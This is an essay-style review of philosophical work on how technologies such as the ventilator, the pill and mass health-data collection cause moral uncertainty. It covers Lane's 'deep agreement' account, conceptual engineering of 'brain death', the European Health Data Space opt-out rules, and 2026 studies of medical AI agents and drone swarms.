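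Their distinction between inquiry and controversy also means they need not treat every heated argument as a sign of disruption, since a quarrel between people with fixed positions does not count as inquiry. It is less clear what they should say about Popper's stubborn scientist, who defends a fixed position for years and may serve the common inquiry by doing so.

Lane also objects that the account misses what is irreducibly social about disruption. According to the 2022 paper, uncertainty typically starts with individuals, and a group is uncertain when its members are. Lane thinks this sounds like a count of uncertain people. He agrees instead with Nickel's 2020 statement that "we are in a condition of moral disruption together".

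The ventilator case supports Lane's view. A doctor in 1960 might have convinced herself that her patient was dead, but she could not have ended the uncertainty alone, because colleagues and relatives could still have accused her of killing him. The pill fits his view less well, since a student could settle her own attitude to casual sex, and Nickel and colleagues think that some groups resolved such questions for themselves. Lane uses the ventilator as his example throughout, which may make disruption look more uniformly social than it is. He prefers to be read as saying that the epistemic account is incomplete, not that it is simply false.

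### Deep agreement

Lane's alternative starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's puzzle about how learning a word could give someone a rule that settles all later cases. A doctor who had learned the word "dead" and wondered whether it covered a patient on a ventilator would have needed a second rule for applying the first to such patients, and then a third for applying the second. If her own understanding were the only standard, whatever seemed right to her would be right. Saul Kripke argued that the same doubt can arise even about a sum such as 57 + 68.

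In Lane's view, the standard comes from the community, whose members mostly agree, without having discussed it, on what counts as going on in the same way. He calls this "deep agreement" and thinks people need it even to disagree. Two doctors can argue about whether a patient has died only if they broadly agree on the signs of death. Lane builds partly on the work of Julia Hermann, who in *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Moral Certainty* treats moral certainty as the certainty of morally competent people.

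Lane describes social disruption as the breakdown of deep agreement. Offering more reasons does not help, because people no longer share the standards for judging them. The disruption ends when the community agrees again, and the response it then recognizes as appropriate counts as having been the right way to go on all along. Lane concedes that this leaves something to moral luck. His account also makes it hard to say that a community has settled on the wrong answer, as critics of the Harvard criteria for brain death believe one did. He leaves it to ethics to decide which resolutions are progress, but says little about how ethicists could judge the community's agreement if, as he holds, their own standards depend on it.

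Lane does admit one weakness in his account, which is that it cannot explain why people stop agreeing, because it holds that nothing deeper explains why they agree. A technology is therefore only the occasion for a breakdown in agreement, and nobody can "get ahead" of it. This seems too pessimistic about the ventilator, since Lane himself traces its disruptive power to the ambiguous circumstances it created. He can fairly reply that new circumstances do not explain why agreement failed this time, when doctors had adapted to so many other novelties without such a failure. Nickel and colleagues do not fully explain this either, but they can say more about who will face which question, because that depends partly on access and expertise.

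Lane's theory handles the case of social media better. Groups that no longer share standards of fact or value have lost what he means by deep agreement, even if every member feels certain. In the 2022 paper, inquiry depends on a conversation in which consensus is still possible, and Lane asks what makes such a conversation possible. The two accounts could therefore be combined, with Lane's explaining when inquiry can take place and the paper's explaining what people then do. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel do not appear to have published a reply.

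### Can a new concept restore moral guidance?

Conceptual engineering is the deliberate assessment and improvement of concepts, and "brain death" is a standard example. Hopster and Löhr argue that when people do this in response to a new technology, they mainly want to preserve a concept's function rather than improve it. "Brain death" did well by that standard. Nickel and colleagues quote an observation that the definition of death changed drastically while the rule against taking organs from living donors stayed the same. Surgeons could follow the old rule and still take organs from patients whom earlier doctors would have considered alive.

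Halsband, writing in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, thinks that people often overstate what such a concept can do. In her view, a clear description of the patient will give doctors and relatives moral guidance again only if the concept is connected to the moral considerations that the guidance comes from. She proposes to make this connection through reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until these support one another.

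The reception of the Harvard criteria supports Lane. Doctors could use them to recognize a condition, but critics could still ask why a person in that condition should count as dead. The criteria also gave families no guidance on how to regard the organs. Reflective equilibrium could help with such questions, but if Lane is right, a good answer is not enough until other people share it. A hospital ethicist might work out a coherent view of brain death, and relatives who could see the patient's chest rising and falling might still not accept it.

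## What the account asks of those who govern new technology

The norms for the ventilator had largely settled by the time Nickel wrote about it, so he also considers the mass collection of health data, where the outcome is still open. Hospitals share patient records and scans with private partners, and analysts combine these with data from health apps. This may help doctors spot disease early and monitor chronic illness. It may also expose private information, or lead to unfair decisions about marginalized people because there is less data about them. Nickel assumes, for the sake of argument, that nobody can yet know whether society should accept these practices. Patients must still decide whether to share their data, without knowing whether they owe it to others or are free to refuse.

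### Carla's data

In his earlier chapter, Nickel traces this uncertainty to the open-endedness, opacity and persistence of health data. Data is open-ended because analysts can keep drawing new conclusions from it, especially when they combine it with other data or use it in a new setting. A hospital that collects a patient's records to treat her might later use them to classify her as unlikely to benefit from treatment.

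The analysis is often opaque as well. Nickel gives the example of a deep-learning system that classified people as gay or straight from their profile photographs more accurately than human judges did. Such systems find their own patterns in the examples they are trained on, and nobody knew which features this one relied on. Companies also keep some algorithms secret. Nickel sees a problem when experts don't understand an algorithm or won't explain it. He does not think patients need to understand it themselves, since people rely on experts' knowledge all the time.

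Finally, data persists and is cheap to store and copy, so it can reach organizations whose motives differ from those of the hospital that collected it. These organizations can derive new profiles from the data and pass those on too.

Nickel imagines a patient, Carla, who has a serious health problem and has recently moved to a new area. At the hospital she conceals a past pregnancy and past depression to keep them out of her data. If the hospital will protect her record and use it only for research that could help similar patients, she is arguably acting dishonestly and unfairly. But if the record will end up in commercial profiling, she is probably just protecting her privacy.

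Carla also can't tell what kind of transfer she would be making. Her data might be a gift, for which someone should be grateful, the price of her treatment, or a sort of tax on everyone for the common good. Nickel argues that the same transfer cannot be both a pure gift and a price or tax. The legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen has defended a duty to share health data out of solidarity, which would make the transfer a tax. But he assumes that a government agency or a hospital system will hold the data, and Carla has no assurance that a company won't hold hers.

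Much of what Carla doesn't know is factual, above all who will use her data and for what. Her case is therefore a less clear example of moral uncertainty than the ventilator, but it is easier to govern, because a law that restricts the use of data can settle some of these facts. The law would not settle how much she owes to strangers who might benefit.

### Why both accounts support the same advice

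On the harm account, people who don't know whether they ought to share their data are already being harmed. Nickel concludes that we should prevent or mitigate this harm where possible, or compensate for it. On the qualified harm account, the uncertainty might be harmless, because the new practices might be moral progress or people might be deliberating virtuously about them. But nobody knows yet whether these exceptions apply, so there is at least a serious risk of harm, and whoever creates such a risk has a duty to reduce it. Both accounts therefore support the same precautions.

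Advocates of the two accounts may still act differently. Nickel cites a 2014 remark by Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, that fear of data mining was causing 100,000 deaths a year. Someone who accepts the qualified account could easily dismiss patients' uncertainty as a minor drawback of better medicine if they agree with Page or enjoy debating the issue. Nickel thinks such people may need reminding that their own view obliges them to take the risk seriously. An advocate of the harm account would count the uncertainty as a harm however promising the technology looked.

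The accounts also differ more over compensation than over precautions. Suppose it later becomes clear that mass data collection was already determinately a change for the better when Carla agonized over it. On the qualified account, her uncertainty did her no harm, so there is nothing to compensate her for, while on the harm account there still is. Neither account determines how much medical progress a society should give up to spare people uncertainty, or who should pay.

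### Professional norms, oversight and hazard reduction

Robert Baker holds that a profession can avoid lasting disruption by setting clear norms early. In his history, the American Medical Association failed to do this for the ventilator and the allocation of kidney dialysis, so people outside the profession took over the moral deliberation, and bioethics began. Nickel objects that many disruptive technologies have no authoritative, cohesive and trusted profession to set the norms. Doctors controlled the ventilator, but Carla's data may pass through the hands of hospital managers, software developers and marketing firms.

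As one response, Nickel suggests that data scientists could build such a profession by adopting formal standards for using a professional title and evaluating one another's work, as doctors and engineers do. This could give patients a reason to trust whoever handles their data, though it would take time. A profession can also have a stake in how a moral question is answered, as critics of the Harvard committee on brain death complained.

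Nickel also considers "systemic oversight", a proposal by Effy Vayena and Alessandro Blasimme. Regulators would adjust their rules as data practices changed, and research participants would help make decisions about their data. For example, a region could decide collectively that everyone should share health data for the common benefit, and compensate people for leaks or unexpected effects of profiling. Its residents would then know what their community expected of them. The compensation would cover the consequences of sharing but not the uncertainty people had already lived through.

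But flexible rules can also make obligations less clear. Suppose one region treats data sharing as a duty, its neighbor treats it as a gift, and both revise their policies every few years. Each may be responding sensibly to local conditions, but a patient who moves between them cannot form stable expectations about what she owes or whom to trust. Even if she stays at home, her data may cross the border. Nickel acknowledges that uniform restrictions on every use would be clearer but less flexible, and he leaves the question of how to balance clarity and flexibility to further research.

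A partial solution is to keep patients' basic duties and protections fixed and let regulators revise the technical rules for applying them. Transplantation is a precedent for this approach and also a warning about it. The rule that donors must be dead before surgeons remove their vital organs stayed the same, but new criteria for death changed what surgeons could do under it.

Hazard reduction instead limits what is at stake when people are uncertain. Organizations could delete data after a set period unless they had shown it was important, or collect it only to answer a specific research question. Nickel thinks that strict versions of these policies would block innovation and lead to deaths. He is more hopeful about "privacy by design", building safeguards into a technology from the start, although some research depends on information that can be traced to a person. If such safeguards worked,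 Carla might still not know whether she ought to share her data, but a mistake would harm her less.

Nickel's least demanding proposal is for health authorities to admit openly that patients face real uncertainty. Although this would not tell patients what to do, it would show respect for those who find the decision hard and might help them see that their difficulty isn't a personal failing.

### What the European Health Data Space settles

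Since Nickel wrote, the European Union has adopted a regulation that answers much of the legal question. The European Health Data Space came into force in March 2025 but does not yet fully apply. It requires hospitals, makers of wellness apps and many other holders of health data to make it available for secondary use, that is, for purposes other than those for which they collected it. Public authorities (health data access bodies) will decide who may use the data. Both companies and universities can apply, and the permitted research includes developing products and training AI systems. Users may not use the data to advertise, raise insurance premiums or make other decisions that harm the people it describes. They must work in a secure computing environment and may take away only non-personal data.

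Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason. This would help Carla, who could tell her doctor about her depression and still keep the information from most researchers.

But the protection has gaps. Member states may let public health bodies, or others acting for them, use the data of people who have opted out, if the purpose is important enough and they cannot get the data in time by other means. Misek, Bencze and colleagues explain in *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (2026) that an opt-out does not automatically carry over from one country to another. If Carla's recent move had taken her across a border, she might have to opt out again. Each country also decides whether patients may opt out of the use of their records for treatment. The non-binding guideline acknowledges that these differences make it hard to give the public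 a uniform explanation. In *Opt-out from secondary use under the EHDS Regulation* (2025), a position paper from the European biobank organization BBMRI-ERIC, patient advocates call for harmonized implementation.

Official information can add to the confusion. In a flyer, the Portuguese health agency SPMS (2025) tells readers that their data may be used "with their consent". But the law permits secondary use by default, so the data of people who do nothing can be used without their consent.

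The regulation also leaves open whether Carla's data is a gift, a price or a tax. The default looks most like a tax from which anyone may claim an exemption. Nobody asks Carla first, so her data is hardly a gift, and she loses nothing by refusing, so it isn't a price. The exceptions to the opt-out look even more like a tax. But Cohen's argument for a duty to pay this tax assumed that no commercial company would hold the data, and the regulation lets companies use it. Carla would still not know whether she ought to refuse, even though she was allowed to.

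A permit system also cannot fully control what happens to data later. In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, Inoue and Viberg Johansson discuss how data from UK Biobank, a major British resource for medical research, appeared for sale on overseas websites in April 2026. Someone had apparently passed it on after researchers received approved access. The data contained no names or contact details, and officials believed nobody had bought it. UK Biobank is outside the European scheme, whose secure environments should make such copying harder. But they point out that removing the influence of data from an AI model trained on it can be technically difficult. They call for oversight to continue after access is approved, but warn that slow and complicated controls can drive researchers to insecure workarounds.

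### When confident people may be uncertain

Opt-out rates do not measure how many people are uncertain, because someone may opt out from conviction or from doubt. Nickel suspects that public debate also hides uncertainty. Some people may escape the discomfort of not knowing their obligations by clinging to old norms, and others by embracing new ones too quickly. Optimists and pessimists about nanotechnology, for instance, may both sound certain because the question is so unsettled. He thinks we should respond to such quarrels with compassion and create stability and dialogue, instead of treating them only as contests between fixed positions.

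Nickel speculates that conviction may be a way to escape uncertainty, but his later work with Kudina and van de Poel gives some reason to doubt this. They found that the people who had to decide whether to use a technology were often uncertain, while people farther away took sides. If conviction were mainly a way to escape uncertainty, we would expect more of it among those who had to decide. People at a distance may have less to lose by being wrong, or may bring existing political loyalties to the dispute.

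Researchers could test the idea by interviewing the same people repeatedly from the time a technology appears. If Nickel is right, many firm supporters and opponents should first have gone through a period of doubt. People who score high on scales of intolerance of uncertainty should also take sides sooner, some for the technology and some against it. Researchers could also give some participants a clear provisional rule for sharing health data and see whether their opinions become less extreme. It would count against Nickel if people's positions followed their earlier politics or financial interests and never wavered. Without such evidence, officials who treat opponents as secretly unsure risk condescending to people who have good reasons for their views.

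Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, make the related suggestion that people's confident opinions about AI may be symptoms of a wider disorientation over what kinds of things exist and what counts as evidence. But they distinguish this disorientation from individual uncertainty, and think a society can be disoriented even if many of its members feel sure of themselves. Nickel suspects that some of those members are covering up doubt. Interviews that found no earlier doubt would therefore count against Nickel's view but not against theirs.

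### Medical AI and drone swarms

Two works from 2026 apply Nickel's research to AI, though neither adopts the harm account or the qualified harm account. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) discusses networks of AI agents that could order tests or adjust medication with little human involvement. It cites the 2020 paper only for the precedent of ventilation and transplantation, and the 2022 paper as a study of how contraception changed sexual morality.

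Their own contribution is to ask how such networks might change the way doctors and patients make decisions, relate to one another and perceive medicine. If the systems become better than doctors at diagnosis, for example, failing to use one could come to count as negligence. Patients may also trade their privacy for effective care, which would make their data a price in the sense that troubled Carla. And if no person or system is clearly accountable for a mistake, an injured patient may not know who owes her an explanation. This last possibility comes closest to moral uncertainty as Nickel describes it, although Ranisch and Salloch present it mainly as a drawback that patients may have to accept.

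Lane doubts that anyone can anticipate a disruption. Ranisch and Salloch aim only to identify realistic possibilities. Because nobody can know the full effects in advance, they recommend introducing these systems gradually and favoring designs that people can reverse or adapt. Reversibility would limit the damage from a bad choice, but frequent changes, like flexible data rules, could leave doctors and patients unsure which rules applied.

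Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, considers teams of human operators and drone swarms in disaster response. He draws on the 2022 paper to argue that designers cannot just identify a fixed set of values and build them into a technology, because the technology may change those values. He adds that if drones can work without tiring, institutions may come to expect continuous preparedness. He also describes a remote triage system that assigns some casualties to a "violet" category because operators cannot ethically classify a person as dead from a distance. As with "brain death", the designers needed a new category for people whose condition was unclear, but here it was unclear because remote observation is limited, not because of doubt about what death is.

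Longo attributes to the 2022 paper the view that value change can be disruptive by causing uncertainty, by prompting collective inquiry, or by quietly settling into new routines. The third fits the paper poorly, because Nickel and colleagues wanted to explain why some moral changes are disruptive while others happen quietly. If emergency services gradually came to expect constant surveillance and nobody felt doubt about it, their account would give little reason to call the change disruptive, and regulators who watched only for moral uncertainty would miss it.
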